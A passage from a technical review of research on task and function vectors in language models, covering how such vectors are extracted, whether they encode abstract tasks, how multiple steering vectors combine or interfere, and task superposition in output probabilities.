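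With three, five or ten examples, the mean cosine similarity between the fitted and actual vectors was at least 0.925, and the mean R² (the share of variation that the fit explains) was at least 0.875. The fit also passed a test against a null hypothesis, which matters because the cosines could be high simply because the vectors for different examples were already nearly parallel. Least squares doesn't require the weights to be positive or to add up to one, so the fitted vectors are not necessarily convex combinations.

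The researchers also tested the fitted vector by inserting it into prompts without examples, and it recovered most of the accuracy that the actual function vector gave. The remaining gap could come from interactions between examples that a fixed weighted sum can't capture.

Examples don't contribute equally. On ordinary tasks, the heads mostly give more weight to the latest ones. To test whether content also matters, Wang and colleagues wrote prompts in which two of every three examples were ambiguous. In a past-tense task, for instance, "put → put" could also mean "copy the word", unlike "go → went".

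In one such task with ten examples, the unambiguous ones were the third, sixth and ninth. If the heads attended to all ten equally, these three would receive 30% of the attention on examples. They received 32% when the researchers blocked attention between examples, and 61% when examples could attend to earlier ones, as they normally do. On some other tasks, the heads clearly favoured unambiguous examples even when attention between examples was blocked.

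Interaction between examples could improve the vector by changing where the heads attend, which depends on queries and keys, or what information they take from there, which depends on values. Wang and colleagues separated these effects by taking queries and keys from either an ordinary run or one with the interaction blocked, and values from either run. For example, accuracy might be 40% with everything from the blocked run, 60% with only queries and keys from the ordinary run, 45% with only values from the ordinary run, and 70% with all three from the ordinary run. Ordinary queries and keys then add 20 points when values come from the blocked run and 25 when they come from the ordinary run, so on average they contribute 22.5 points of the 30-point gain, and values contribute 7.5.

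In the real data, queries and keys usually contributed more than values, and more consistently. Changes to the values sometimes made the function vector worse. Interaction between examples therefore helps mainly by directing attention to the examples that identify the task. These experiments all use simple word tasks, so they don't show whether examples of multi-step reasoning add up in the same way.

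### Does the vector encode the abstract task?

*Causality ≠ Invariance* (Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson, 2026) found that function vectors for the same relation were nearly orthogonal when one came from open-ended prompts and the other from multiple-choice prompts. If a function vector represented "give the opposite" abstractly, it should be much the same in both formats, and in English and French. The paper tested seven relations, including antonyms, synonyms and cause and effect, in two Llama 3.1 and two Qwen 2.5 models. In Llama 3.1 70B, vectors from the same type of question had a mean cosine similarity of 0.90, even though they covered different relations.

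These two results may be less independent than they look. Suppose each function vector is the sum of a format part f and a task part c, all the parts are perpendicular, and all the format parts have one length and all the task parts another. Two tasks in the same format then have a cosine of

‖f‖² / (‖f‖² + ‖c‖²)

If ‖f‖² / (‖f‖² + ‖c‖²) is 0.90, the same task in two formats has a cosine of ‖c‖² / (‖f‖² + ‖c‖²) = 0.10. Nearly orthogonal vectors could therefore contain an identical task part c that is much shorter than the format part f. This is consistent with a result from Opiełka and colleagues, who identified the same causally important heads when they moved head outputs from prompts in one format into prompts in another.

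They also searched for heads that represent the relation regardless of format. For each head, they computed the cosine similarity between its outputs on every pair of prompts from a set of 1,050, then measured how well high similarity matched pairs with the same relation. They call the sum of the best heads' outputs a concept vector. In every model, the top 20 heads by this measure and the top 20 by causal effect had at most four heads in common.

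Since the researchers chose these heads for their consistency across formats, it is more informative to see what the vectors do. They gave Llama 3.1 70B prompts with three antonym examples, then two English-to-French translations, then a query such as "salty". Without steering, the model gave the first token of the French translation a probability of 49% and "sweet" only 2%. Adding antonym vectors from different formats produced these changes, in percentage points:

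| Format the vector came from | Function vector | Concept vector |
|---|---|---|
| Open-ended, English | "sweet" +56 | "sweet" +49 |
| Open-ended, French | "su" +31, "dou" +27 | "sweet" +54 |
| Multiple-choice | opening bracket +53 | "sweet" +35 |

"Su" and "dou" begin French words for "sweet", and a bracket begins an answer in the multiple-choice prompts. The function vectors therefore transferred the relation and also the language or layout of their source prompts, while the concept vectors transferred mostly the relation.

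Concept vectors had almost no effect on prompts without examples, so they can strengthen a task that the prompt already shows but can't start one. Opiełka and colleagues leave open whether concept vectors identify the task for the function-vector heads to carry out or belong to a separate backup mechanism.

Subtracting a baseline in the same format should remove much of the part of the vector that reflects format. Nadaf (2026), in *Steerable but Not Decodable*, did this by subtracting the mean activation for prompts without examples from the mean for prompts with them. The study tested 12 tasks in six models, worded each task in eight ways, and applied the vectors from each wording to all the others. On the tasks with the best results in Llama-3.1-8B, changing the wording lowered accuracy by less than 10 percentage points. The largest drop was 17.6 points, on English-to-Spanish translation.

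Once the task was known, the cosine similarity between two wordings' vectors barely helped predict transfer between them, so a low cosine is a poor reason to expect a vector to fail on another wording. However, Nadaf's test was easier than Opiełka and colleagues'. Every wording contained a keyword that identified the task, as in "antonym(X) =", and none was multiple-choice. The vectors might therefore have strengthened an instruction already in the prompt.

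### Available just before the answer

The original methods read the last token before the answer. In *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models*, Li, Campbell and colleagues (2025) asked whether the task vector is also present at earlier tokens. They used 14 simple tasks in Gemma 3 models with 4, 12 and 27 billion weights. Each example had a question after "Q:" and an answer after "A:".

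A linear probe was trained to identify the task from the activation at each formatting token. The same token's activation was also overwritten in a prompt without examples, to test whether the model would then perform the task. After one complete example, the probe was almost perfect at every formatting token. But on most tasks, overwriting worked only at the colon after "A", immediately before the answer. At the other formatting tokens, accuracy stayed close to zero.

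The probe also did well on a subset of tasks with shared vocabulary, so its success probably doesn't come only from vocabulary differences, which could make some tasks easy to identify. This is another case where information can be read from an activation but doesn't have the expected effect on the output.

Li and colleagues partly restored the task by taking activations from the colon after "Q" and inserting them at the final colon. Some of the necessary information must therefore be present at the earlier colon, even though inserting it there has little effect. Insertion fails at other tokens partly because the model predicts the answer at the final colon, so a vector anywhere else can help only if later attention carries it there.

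Task vectors from the final colon improved with more examples, roughly in line with the model's ordinary accuracy. The exceptions were two tasks that required counting colours or fruits in a list of three words. The models got much better at counting with more examples, but even with 32 examples, the task vectors recovered less than half of that accuracy.

A vector can also represent only the next part of a longer task. When a prompt asked for different operations on successive words, the vector from the final colon usually restored only the first operation. Vectors for later operations formed at the commas just before their answers. Inserting vectors only at the commas didn't fully restore those operations, so the model seems to spread its representation of such a task over several tokens.

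Xiong and colleagues found similar evidence with a method that intervenes at many tokens. For any attention head, they write the output with examples as

u = wu′ + b

where u′ is the output with the examples masked out, w is the share of attention left on the other tokens, and b is what the head reads from the examples. They averaged w and b over prompts and applied them, layer by layer, to a prompt without examples. This gave Qwen3-8B 60.2% on list reversal, compared with 67.2% for real examples and 21.1% for a function vector.

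In Qwen3-4B, limiting the method to the tokens of the fixed template, which exclude the list and the answer, left accuracy on translation at 67% but reduced accuracy on reversal from 39% to 8%. Changes at a few fixed tokens are therefore enough for some tasks, while others require changes at the tokens that hold the content.

### Training the vector

An extracted task vector can be poor because the model represents the task badly or because the extraction method misses part of the representation. *Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) found that task vectors in small transformers are often weak and mixed with information about the query. It added a term to the training objective that strengthens the vectors and makes them form at a set location in the model.

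Yang, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Task Vectors, Learned Not Extracted*, leave the model unchanged and train the vector itself. They add θ to an activation while the model reads a query x without examples, and adjust θ by gradient descent to minimize

−log P(y | x, θ)

where y is the correct answer. For Llama-3.1-8B, this means training 4,096 numbers. The test covered seven tasks, three of which were word tasks from Todd and colleagues' study and four of which were text classification. These were the average accuracies in different settings:

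| Where the vectors went | Hendel's method | Todd's method | Trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last token, layer 16 | 37.8% | 37.3% | 83.5% |
| Fourth token, layer 16 | 2.2% | 2.7% | 78.4% |
| Last five tokens, layer 16 | 18.0% | 31.9% | 86.4% |
| Last token, with eight examples in the prompt | 56.1% | 74.8% | 84.6% |

The trained vectors did better than eight examples alone, which gave slightly under 80%. They also beat extracted vectors at every layer and still had some effect in late layers, where extracted vectors mostly fail. So a layer that seems unable to use a task vector may be able to use a different one.

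Training uses the correct answers, though, so a trained vector shows what one vector can make the model do, not what the model computes from examples. Like a subspace trained for its effect on the output, the vector might work through a mechanism that the model doesn't normally use.

The trained vectors also depend heavily on the words in the answers. Five training runs on the same task gave similar vectors, while vectors for different tasks were mostly dissimilar, except those for SNLI and RTE. Both of these datasets ask whether one sentence follows from another, and both use the answers "true" and "false". Yang and colleagues applied the SNLI vector to the other tasks and got 46.2% on RTE and at most 1.3% on the rest. They interpret this as limited transfer, but 46.2% is about what random guessing between two answers would give, so the vector may have transferred the answer words without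 the ability to choose between them.

### From the vector to the answer

Later layers contain many non-linear steps, but Yang and colleagues found that a trained vector passes through them in a largely linear way. They studied this in most detail on film reviews, which the model had to label "positive" or "negative". If H is the final activation without the vector and H′ the one with it, they proposed that for every review

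H′ − H ≈ Wθ

where W is a matrix that depends on the layer where they add θ. They estimated W by adding many slightly altered versions of θ and recording the changes in the final activation. From W they calculated a new vector that should raise the logits of both "positive" and "negative". Adding it worked about as well as the trained vector at most layers.

Any matrix can be split into a rotation (possibly with a reflection) and a stretch. The rotation was large for vectors added in early layers, turning them towards the unembedding vectors of the answer words, but small for vectors added in late layers, which mainly changed in length. This explains why unembedding an early vector gives apparently random words, while unembedding a late one gives words related to the task. Nadaf's function vectors show the same pattern. They worked best in layers 2 to 8, and even those with over 90% accuracy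 gave incoherent lists of words when unembedded.

Much of the vector's effect comes through attention heads. Yang and colleagues multiplied the vector by the value and output matrices of every head in later layers, then inserted the sum of the results in place of the vector. This restored much of the gain in accuracy. Switching off the 10% of heads that mattered most for using the vector lowered accuracy far more than switching off a random 10%.

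The linear formula also limits what the vector can do in the review task. If every review's final activation shifts by the same Wθ, the gap between the "positive" and "negative" logits changes by the same amount for every review. The shift can make both words more likely than other words and can correct a general bias towards one of them. It can't help the model tell good reviews from bad ones, so the model must already have represented each review's sentiment before the vector had any effect.

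No single shift of the final activation could produce the antonym of every word, because each query needs its own answer. Todd and colleagues found that function vectors lose most of their effect when added in late layers, and concluded that the vectors trigger non-linear computations in those layers instead of acting on the output directly. The linear account may therefore hold for tasks with a few fixed answers but not for tasks in which the vector has to start a separate lookup for each word.

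## What happens when vectors are added

If one vector can make a model perform a task, adding several might make it do more than one thing at once. Researchers add vectors for three purposes. The first is to create a composite task, such as finding the last country in a list and naming its capital. The second is to combine several attributes in one response, such as German and brevity. The third is to mix alternative tasks, such as translating a word into French or into Spanish. For the first two, researchers can check whether a single output satisfies every part. No single answer is right for both alternative tasks, so researchers need to measure how the model divides its probability between them.

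### Building a task from parts

Todd and colleagues tested composite tasks on lists such as "Italy, Russia, China, Japan, France". They extracted function vectors for copying the first item (Italy), giving the first item's capital (Rome) and copying the last item (France). From these they computed a vector for a fourth task, giving the last item's capital (Paris):

v(last, capital) = v(last, copy) + v(first, capital) − v(first, copy)

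This is the parallelogram rule behind king − man + woman, applied to tasks instead of words. It holds exactly if every function vector is the sum of a part s for which item to select and a part t for what to do with it:

(s_last + t_copy) + (s_first + t_capital) − (s_first + t_copy) = s_last + t_capital

Later layers can then look up the word "Paris".

The table shows GPT-J's accuracy on eight tasks of this kind. The vectors went into prompts without examples.

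| Task on the last item | Ten examples | Extracted vector | Composed vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capitalize first letter | 75% | 76% | 95% |
| Capitalize | 91% | 64% | 76% |
| Country to capital | 32% | 15% | 60% |
| Product to company | 35% | 30% | 41% |
| Singular to plural | 90% | 28% | 29% |
| Present to past | 89% | 18% | 29% |
| Opposite | 25% | 2% | 7% |
| English to French | 45% | 16% | 6% |

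The composed vector did better than the extracted one on seven tasks, though by only one point on plurals. On three tasks, it also did better than giving GPT-J ten examples. For instance, GPT-J named the last country's capital more often with the composed vector than when it had to infer the rule from examples.

Low scores in the last column don't always mean that addition failed. On plurals, the composed vector did as well as the extracted one, so perhaps neither vector captures the task well. Translation into French is a clearer failure of addition, because composing the vector lowered accuracy from 16% to 6%. Todd and colleagues suggest that composition works when selecting a word and transforming it use separate mechanisms, but they don't explain why this would apply to capitals and not to French.

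*Finding Visual Task Vectors* (2024) applied the same rule to an image model. To combine filling in a missing region with segmenting the image, the paper added the two tasks' vectors and subtracted the vector for an identity task.

The subtraction removes what the added vectors share. If each vector contains the same part f for the format of the prompt, the sum of two contains 2f without the subtraction. Opiełka and colleagues' cosines suggest that f can make up most of a function vector.

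Shi, Wei and Inoue (2026), in *On the Additive Compositionality of Task Vectors in Vision–Language Models*, studied models that take both images and text. They built complex visual reasoning tasks with clearly defined subtasks and extracted task vectors from the activations at text tokens. The sum of the subtasks' vectors approximated the complex task's vector well. They concluded from an analysis of individual tokens that the complex task's representation is a sum of the subtasks' representations.

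A high similarity between two such vectors needs a baseline, because a shared format alone can make them similar. Suppose the format component f accounts for 90% of each subtask vector's squared length, and the complex task's vector is f plus the two task-specific parts, with all components perpendicular. The sum of the correct subtask vectors then has a cosine similarity of 0.98 with the complex task's vector, but the sum of two unrelated subtask vectors still reaches 0.88. Evidence for composition comes from the difference between these figures, or from showing that adding the sum to the model's activations makes it perform the complex task.

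Other results suggest that a single vector is not enough for many tasks, however researchers obtain it. In *One Task Vector is not Enough*, Tikhonov, Oseledets and Tutubalina (2026) tested Llama-3-8B on 3,096 tasks derived from the Alpaca instruction dataset, with 30 input-output pairs each. Task vectors worked best at an intermediate layer, around the 15th, and much better for some types of task than for others. Complex tasks relied on several vectors, each specific to a subtask.

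This is compatible with Shi and colleagues' result. A summed vector inserts every subtask at one token, which may be enough when the answer is short, but a longer answer may need each vector at the point where its subtask begins. In Gemma 3, vectors for later operations formed at the commas just before their answers, which fits this explanation.

### A task vector as one blended example

*Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* derives a limit on what a single vector can do. It conjectures that an inserted task vector acts like one example whose input and output are blends of the inputs and outputs in the original prompt.

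The derivation uses a simplified transformer without softmax in its attention. Each prompt contains pairs of vectors related by y = Wx, with a new random matrix W every time, and the model has to predict the output for a new x. It can do so as follows:

1. From n examples, a layer estimates the matrix as W′ = y₁x₁ᵀ + … + yₙxₙᵀ, up to a constant factor, and predicts W′x for the query x.
2. At the arrow token, attention forms weighted sums of the examples, x̄ = Σβᵢxᵢ and ȳ = Σβᵢyᵢ. Together these are the task vector.
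3. In a prompt with no other examples, this blend is the only one available, so the estimate becomes W′ = ȳx̄ᵀ and the prediction is ȳ(x̄·x).

The rank of a matrix is the number of dimensions its outputs span. With n examples, W′ can have rank up to n. With only the task vector, its rank is one, because every prediction is a multiple of ȳ.

A rank-one matrix W = abᵀ can swap two nonzero vectors x and y only if y = x or y = −x. Every output of W is a multiple of a, so if W swaps x and y, both are multiples of a, and y = cx for some number c. Applying W to x twice then gives c²x. This must equal x, so c = 1 or c = −1.

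To test this prediction, the researchers combined tasks with their inverses. In the prompt "a → A, B → b, c → C, D →", the rule is to switch the case of the letter, so the model has to check the input before it can answer. These are the results for Llama-7B, with ten examples in the prompts that had examples:

| Task | Vector, forwards only | Vector, backwards only | Examples, both directions | Vector, both directions |
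|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowercase / uppercase | 91% | 99% | 100% | 55% |
| English / French | 84% | 70% | 54% | 35% |
| English / Italian | 78% | 74% | 70% | 47% |
| Present / "-ing" form | 95% | 97% | 80% | 41% |
| Present / past | 91% | 96% | 52% | 33% |
| Singular / plural | 78% | 89% | 76% | 51% |
| Opposites | – | – | 83% | 73% |
| Copying | – | – | 100% | 98% |

The difference between using the vector and using examples is clearest for letter case. With the vector, the model could produce the right letter but couldn't determine which case to use. On some other tasks, examples also worked poorly. When both directions of the present and past task were mixed, accuracy with examples fell to 52%, so the vector is only partly responsible for the low score on that task.

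The two exceptions match the two solutions in the proof. Copying requires y = x, and the researchers treat opposites as y = −x.

However, the theory, taken literally, rules out a task that the vector can do. A rank-one matrix sends every letter to a multiple of one fixed vector, so it couldn't turn 26 letters into 26 separate capitals either, yet the vector scored 91% on that task. Most of the mapping must come from knowledge in Llama-7B's weights, which the vector helps select. The explanation for opposites is also doubtful, because it requires the vectors for "happy" and "sad" to point in exactly opposite directions, and the vectors for joy and sadness in Gemma-2B did not.

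A simpler explanation is that the vector represents a single instruction. Researchers extract it at an arrow that follows a particular query. If that query is "D", the activation may represent "give the lowercase letter" instead of "switch the case", and the vector would then produce the right answer for about half of new queries. This explanation also covers the exceptions, because "give the opposite" and "copy" are single instructions that work in both directions. Sorting the errors by the case of the query used to extract the vector would help decide between the explanations.

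The evidence only partly supports the idea that a task vector acts like one blended example. In the simplified transformers, a task vector did about as well as one ordinary example. In Llama-13B, a vector from ten examples often did much better than one real example, scoring 74% against 58% on translation and 85% against 56% on changes of word form. On factual knowledge the two were nearly equal. The version published at ICLR 2026 describes the vector more loosely, as a single example distilled from the originals, and drops "linear combination" from the conjecture's name.

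If one vector is too limited, several might do better. The researchers kept a few real examples in the prompt and replaced the activation at every arrow, not just the last, with a task vector from a separate set of examples. On the two-way tasks in Llama-13B, this gave the following accuracies:

| Real examples in the prompt | No vector | One vector | A vector at every arrow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 44.8% | 60.4% | 61.8% |
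| 2 | 56.5% | 62.4% | 64.5% |
| 3 | 62.2% | 66.5% | 68.1% |
| 4 | 67.2% | 70.4% | 72.5% |

The extra vectors added only one or two percentage points, about as much as the results varied between trials. The prompts also contained real examples, which could already raise the rank above one. Inserting several vectors without real examples would be a better test of whether rank is the obstacle.

### Why attribute vectors interfere

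To steer for several attributes, the simplest method adds one vector for each:

h′ = h + α₁v₁ + α₂v₂ + …

Interference depends on the angles between the vectors. If v₁ and v₂ have length one and cosine similarity c, adding one unit of each raises the activation's projection onto each by 1 + c, or by 1 if they are perpendicular.

*ORBIT* (Ghasemi, Ziashahabi et al., 2026) measured these cosines for five conversational tones at layer 14 of Llama-3.2-3B. The vectors for concise and expert had a cosine of −0.45, perhaps because experts tend to explain things at length. Adding both raises each reading by only 0.55. Casual and empathetic had a cosine of 0.46, so adding both raises each reading by 1.46, which may be too much if someone tuned the two strengths separately.

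The vectors' lengths also matter. For a set of personality traits in the same model, the longest vector at layer 7 was 2.8 times as long as the shortest. The ratio was only 1.4 at layer 14 and 1.6 at layer 21, and a different trait had the longest vector at each of these layers. If two vectors had a length ratio of 2.8 and a cosine of −0.45, adding both to an activation without rescaling would move it by 1 − 2.8 × 0.45 = −0.26 along the shorter vector's direction, in units of that vector's length, so the activation would move away from the attribute the shorter vector was meant to add.

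Scaling every vector to length one removes the differences in length but doesn't change the angles between vectors. The next table shows several corrections for the concise and expert vectors, which are scaled to length one and have a cosine of −0.45. The last column gives the length of the vector that each method adds to the activation.

| Method | Change in "concise" | Change in "expert" | Length added |
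|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | 0.55 | 0.55 | 1.05 |
| Average | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.52 |
| Make "expert" perpendicular to "concise", then add | 1.00 | 0.35 | 1.34 |
| Multiply both by 1.82, then add | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.91 |

Making the expert vector perpendicular to the concise vector (orthogonalizing it) removes the part that opposes conciseness, but the concise vector still opposes expertise in full. Orthogonalizing the concise vector instead would protect expertise but not conciseness. Larger weights restore both readings, but they make the intervention stronger, and strong steering makes text incoherent. The closer two vectors are to pointing in opposite directions, the stronger the intervention has to be.

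### Comparing ways of adding

*On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (Subbiah, Hall and McKeown, 2026) compared such methods on writing styles, including a formal tone, rhyme and rhetorical questions. The researchers extracted 36 vectors in each of two models, tuned each vector's layer and strength separately, and then steered with two vectors at once. Another language model rated each style's presence and the text's coherence from 0 to 100. The researchers counted a coherence score below 75 as a failure.

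| Method | Qwen2.5-7B: style | Qwen2.5-7B: coherence | Llama3.1-8B: style | Llama3.1-8B: coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orthogonalized sum | 46.8 | 36.8 | 56.5 | 56.0 |
| Separate layers | 49.9 | 40.5 | 53.0 | 47.7 |
| Average of tuned vectors | 45.4 | 47.9 | 52.3 | 65.0 |
| Average of unit vectors, layer 16 | 36.5 | 97.0 | 46.2 | 94.5 |
| Average of unit vectors, layer 20 | 56.4 | 75.9 | 49.2 | 87.6 |

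With every method, the styles were 16 to 40 points weaker than with single vectors. Only the averages of unit vectors kept the text coherent.

These results are weaker evidence about geometry than the names of the methods suggest. When two styles had different best layers, the orthogonalized sum and the average of tuned vectors both reverted to the separate-layers method, so the first three rows partly report results for the same method. The methods also differ in how strongly they steer. Averaging n perpendicular unit vectors gives each style only 1/n of the total strength, so going from two styles to four halves the steering strength for each one.

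This probably explains what happened when Subbiah and colleagues combined up to four styles in summaries and emails. When they averaged unit vectors, the text became more coherent as they added styles, but it expressed each style less. With four styles, most methods scored zero or below on a scale from −2 to 2. The change of task caused some of this weakness, since many single vectors also worked less well on summaries and emails than on the short questions used to extract them.

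### Separate layers and nearly perpendicular vectors

Adding two vectors at separate layers may help because each can be added at the layer where it works best, and the layers in between can process the first before the second is added. But the vectors can still interfere, because the residual stream carries the first forward and the second is added to what remains of it.

In September 2026, Kang, Gurgurov and colleagues reported in *Compositional Multilingual and Behavioral Attribute Steering* that adding vectors works well when they are nearly perpendicular. They used unit vectors in four Llama and Qwen models with 8 to 70 billion weights. The language vectors came from the same kind of text in English and nine other languages, and the conciseness vector came from prompts with and without an instruction such as "Be concise". In Llama-3.1-8B, they added a language vector at layer 6 and the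 conciseness vector at layer 14. When they asked this model in English how vaccines work, it answered with two short lines of slightly ungrammatical German.

The overall score for this pair was the harmonic mean of three measures: how often responses were in the right language, how much shorter they were than baseline responses, and how relevant they were. In all four models, steering generally scored below a prompt that asked for the language and a brief answer, and results varied considerably between languages. Some of that variation may come from measuring length in tokens, since the same content takes more tokens in some languages than in others.

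Combining the language vector with one that made the models refuse less often gave the stronger result, beating prompting on average in all four models. However, prompting is a weak baseline here, because the models often refused even when prompted not to. Combining all three vectors also beat prompting, but the results varied more between languages than they did for either pair.

Kang and colleagues suggest that the cosine between two vectors may predict whether they combine well. All their pairs had cosines close to zero, but language and conciseness had a slightly positive one in later layers, and they offer this as a reason for that pair's weaker results. The evidence for this is weak. The overlap appeared in later layers, but they added the vectors in the first half of each model, and chance alone would also produce near-zero cosines. A small cosine removes one source of interference,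 as the algebra shows, but the language and conciseness results suggest that it doesn't guarantee good steering.

### Rotating instead of adding

Ghasemi and colleagues' own method, ORBIT, turns the activation instead of adding a fixed vector to it:

1. It combines the directions for all the attributes into one subspace. Each attribute contributes its difference of means and one further direction along which its training pairs vary.
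2. At each token, it finds the attributes with a negative reading and weights each one by how negative the reading is.
3. It adds up the weighted directions to get a target direction.
4. It turns the part of the activation inside the subspace towards the target without changing its length, and leaves the rest alone.

Suppose two attributes lie along perpendicular axes and the activation's component in their plane is (−3, −4). The weights are 3 and 4, so the target direction is (0.6, 0.8). The rotation preserves the component's length of 5, so the result is (3, 4). If both coordinates had been positive, the method would have left the activation unchanged.

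Rotation alone had little effect when the activation had only a small component in the subspace, so the full method also adds a small vector along the attributes' directions.

To compare ORBIT with plain addition, the researchers had GPT-4o mini rate each attribute from 0 to 10. They summarized the changes by a geometric mean and made it negative unless every attribute had improved. These are the scores for Llama-3.2-3B:

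| Attributes at once | Tones: addition | Tones: ORBIT | Traits: addition | Traits: ORBIT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.52 | 2.76 | 2.30 | 4.36 |
| 2 | 0.44 | 0.81 | 0.49 | 2.32 |
| 3 | −0.13 | 0.02 | 0.11 | 0.99 |

In all three models that Ghasemi and colleagues tested, ORBIT's score stayed positive with up to three attributes, while addition's score fell below zero with three tones. But ORBIT's score also dropped quickly as attributes were added, and it was almost zero with three tones in this model. In the other two models, addition had slightly higher average ratings for three tones, so ORBIT's advantage there came from balancing the tones more evenly rather than expressing them more strongly.

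Less interference can't be the whole reason for ORBIT's better results, because it also did better with a single attribute. ORBIT intervenes at every layer, whereas researchers usually add vectors at only a few layers to keep the text coherent. Ghasemi and colleagues think this is why it worked on traits such as deception, which addition barely changed. Applying both methods at the same layers would help separate the benefit of rotation from the benefit of intervening at more layers.

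### Combining subspaces

Another approach represents each concept by a matrix instead of a single vector. Triantafyllopoulos, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Conceptors for Semantic Steering*, multiply the activation by a matrix C that keeps some directions and weakens others. If σ measures how strongly a concept's activations extend along a direction, C multiplies that direction by

γ = σ / (σ + a⁻²)

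where a larger setting a keeps more of every direction. Each γ lies between 0 and 1.

Logical operations then replace addition. "Not C" is I − C, where I is the identity matrix, so it keeps whatever C would remove. "A and B" is

(C_A⁻¹ + C_B⁻¹ − I)⁻¹

If both matrices only rescale a direction, the factors γ_A = 0.8 and γ_B = 0.5 combine to 1/(1.25 + 2 − 1) = 0.44. If γ_B is 0.05, the result is about 0.05. "And" therefore keeps a direction only if both concepts use it. Addition, by contrast, is simplest when the concepts share nothing.

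The researchers tested this on Gemma-2-2B with multiple-choice questions. For each question, one answer reflected both concepts, two reflected only one concept each, and one was neutral. The researchers measured overlap as the average squared cosine between the main dimensions of two concepts' subspaces. The overlap was about 0.19 for political leaning and sentiment and about 0.50 for abortion and LGBTQ rights.

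They argue that "and" needs substantial overlap to be meaningful, but the results barely support this. Steering with "and" raised the probability of the answer reflecting both concepts from 26% to 32% for the pair with little overlap, and from 29% to 34% for the pair with more overlap. "Not" had a clearer effect. Steering towards abortion and away from LGBTQ rights raised the probability of the answer about abortion alone from 20% to 27% and lowered that of the answer about LGBTQ rights alone from 31% to 22%.

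Matrices also produced fewer broken outputs when the researchers steered for single concepts. Text became repetitive or incoherent in 13% of settings when they mixed the original activation with the matrix-transformed one, and in 38% when they used only the transformed one. Adding the concept's average activation failed in 58% of settings, but comparing against that figure overstates the advantage over ordinary steering vectors, because an average activation contains much that is unrelated to the concept. When the researchers first subtracted the average activation for random sentences, the failure rate fell to 30%.

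### Learning how to combine

All these methods use a fixed formula to combine attributes. *Compositional Steering of Large Language Models with Steering Tokens* (Radevski, Gashteovski and colleagues, 2026) trains the combination instead. It first trains one new input token for each behaviour, such as answering in Spanish or answering in 10 to 50 words, to have the same effect as the written instruction. It then freezes these tokens and trains another token, which means "and", on pairs of behaviours. The model's weights don't change.

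In Qwen3-8B, the share of responses that satisfied every requirement was:

| Method | Two behaviours, seen in training | Two behaviours, at least one new | Three behaviours, at least one new |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding steering vectors | 1.6% | 0.5% | 0.1% |
| Written instructions | 90.7% | 71.8% | 54.0% |
| Trained tokens without "and" | 81.3% | 62.1% | 33.2% |
| Trained tokens with "and" | 90.9% | 76.9% | 59.5% |

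"Seen" and "new" refer to whether a combination was used to train the "and" token, so for written instructions the gap between the columns only reflects how hard the combinations are.

Interference may not be the reason addition failed almost completely. Steering vectors are already much worse than instructions at imposing a single exact requirement, such as a word count, and the steered text here was mostly broken, with an average quality of 1.1 out of 5. The comparison between the last two rows is more informative, because both use the same tokens for the individual behaviours. Adding the "and" token raised accuracy on new sets of three from 33.2% to 59.5%, although it was trained only on pairs. Replacing it with the model's ordinary token for "and" gave 47.1%, so having a word between the behaviours explains only part of the improvement, and the rest came from learning how to combine them.

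## Several tasks active in one prediction

A single prompt can also mix alternative tasks by including examples of each. Suppose some examples give a sum in digits, such as "11 + 26 → 37", while others give it in English, French or Spanish, such as "33 + 13 → quarante-six". If the examples are in random order and the prompt ends with "91 + 83 →", nothing shows which form the answer should take, so "174", "one hundred and seventy-four", "cent soixante-quatorze" and "ciento setenta y cuatro" are all correct.

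Xiong, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Everything Everywhere All at Once*, gave Llama-3 70B a prompt with 20 examples of each of these four tasks. The model assigned "174" a probability of 52% and the three answers in words 13%, 11% and 22%, which left less than 2% for everything else. They use the term "task superposition" for cases where a model gives substantial probability to the correct answers of several tasks in one prediction. The version published at the ICML conference, Xiong, Cai and colleagues (2025), has the same abstract and main claims.

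A user still gets only one answer per run. Over 1,000 runs with random sampling, the model would write "174" about 520 times and one of the other three answers about 460 times. The plain-language summary on the conference page for *Everything Everywhere All at Once* describes a model that solves equations and translates text "at the same time", which is true only of the probabilities.

### What a single prediction contains

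Most of these answers take several tokens, and a model predicts one token at a time. Xiong and colleagues therefore multiplied the probabilities of an answer's tokens:

P(answer) = P(u₁ | prompt) × P(u₂ | prompt, u₁) × P(u₃ | prompt, u₁, u₂) × …

where u₁, u₂ and so on are the answer's tokens. If the first token of the French answer had a probability of 12% and each of five more had 98%, the whole answer would get about 11%. The tasks compete mainly in the first factor. By the second, the model has already seen the start of a French answer.

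To begin its answer with "cent", the model only has to determine that the answer should be in French and that the sum is at least 100. It can compute the remaining digits after it has selected French. The example therefore shows that four tasks are active at the first token, but not necessarily that the model has computed four complete answers. Tasks with one-token answers avoid this problem, because the model has to compute the whole answer before it can assign that token a high probability.

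### Superposition, composition and switching

Task superposition appears in a model's output probabilities, while feature superposition concerns how activations store concepts. The two have little in common except the name, and a model could have either one without the other.

The answer to a composite task must satisfy every part of the task. "Give the sum in French" is itself composite, since it requires both addition and French. The four alternatives superposed in the example all use the same addition, so the model is mostly dividing its probability between forms of the answer. Xiong and colleagues also tested copying a number and adding two numbers, which are more clearly separate computations.

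In switching, the model performs different tasks one after another, as in Li and colleagues' prompts with a different operation for each word. Only one task is right at any point. The two-way tasks, such as changing the case of a letter, also have one right answer, because the query determines the direction.

### Four sets of tasks

Xiong and colleagues tested GPT-3.5, Llama-3 70B and Qwen-1.5 72B on four sets of tasks. For each set, they ran 100 prompts, each containing 20 random examples of every task in random order. A model that matched the proportions in the prompt would give every task's answer the same probability.

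| Tasks in the prompt | Equal split | What the models did |
|---|---|---|
| Sum in digits, English, French or Spanish | 25% each | Llama-3 favoured digits and Qwen-1.5 favoured English; GPT-3.5 had no strong preference |
| A country's capital, its continent, or its name capitalized | 33% each | GPT-3.5 strongly favoured the capital |
| From "a@b", copy a, copy b or add them | 33% each | All models gave nearly all their probability to the three correct answers |
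| A word's first or last letter, in lower or upper case | 25% each | All models gave the last letter almost no probability and gave a lot to wrong answers |

In every set of three or four tasks, each model had at least two tasks with a non-negligible median probability across prompts. Two is a modest standard for sets of this size. On the four letter tasks, no model can have had more than two active to any meaningful degree.

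The uneven splits probably reflect the models more than the prompts. Llama-3 and Qwen-1.5 favoured different forms of the same sums, although the prompts for both contained equal numbers of examples. The order of the examples might affect the split in a single prompt, because the attention heads that carry a task tend to give more weight to the latest examples, but this effect should roughly average out over 100 shuffled prompts.

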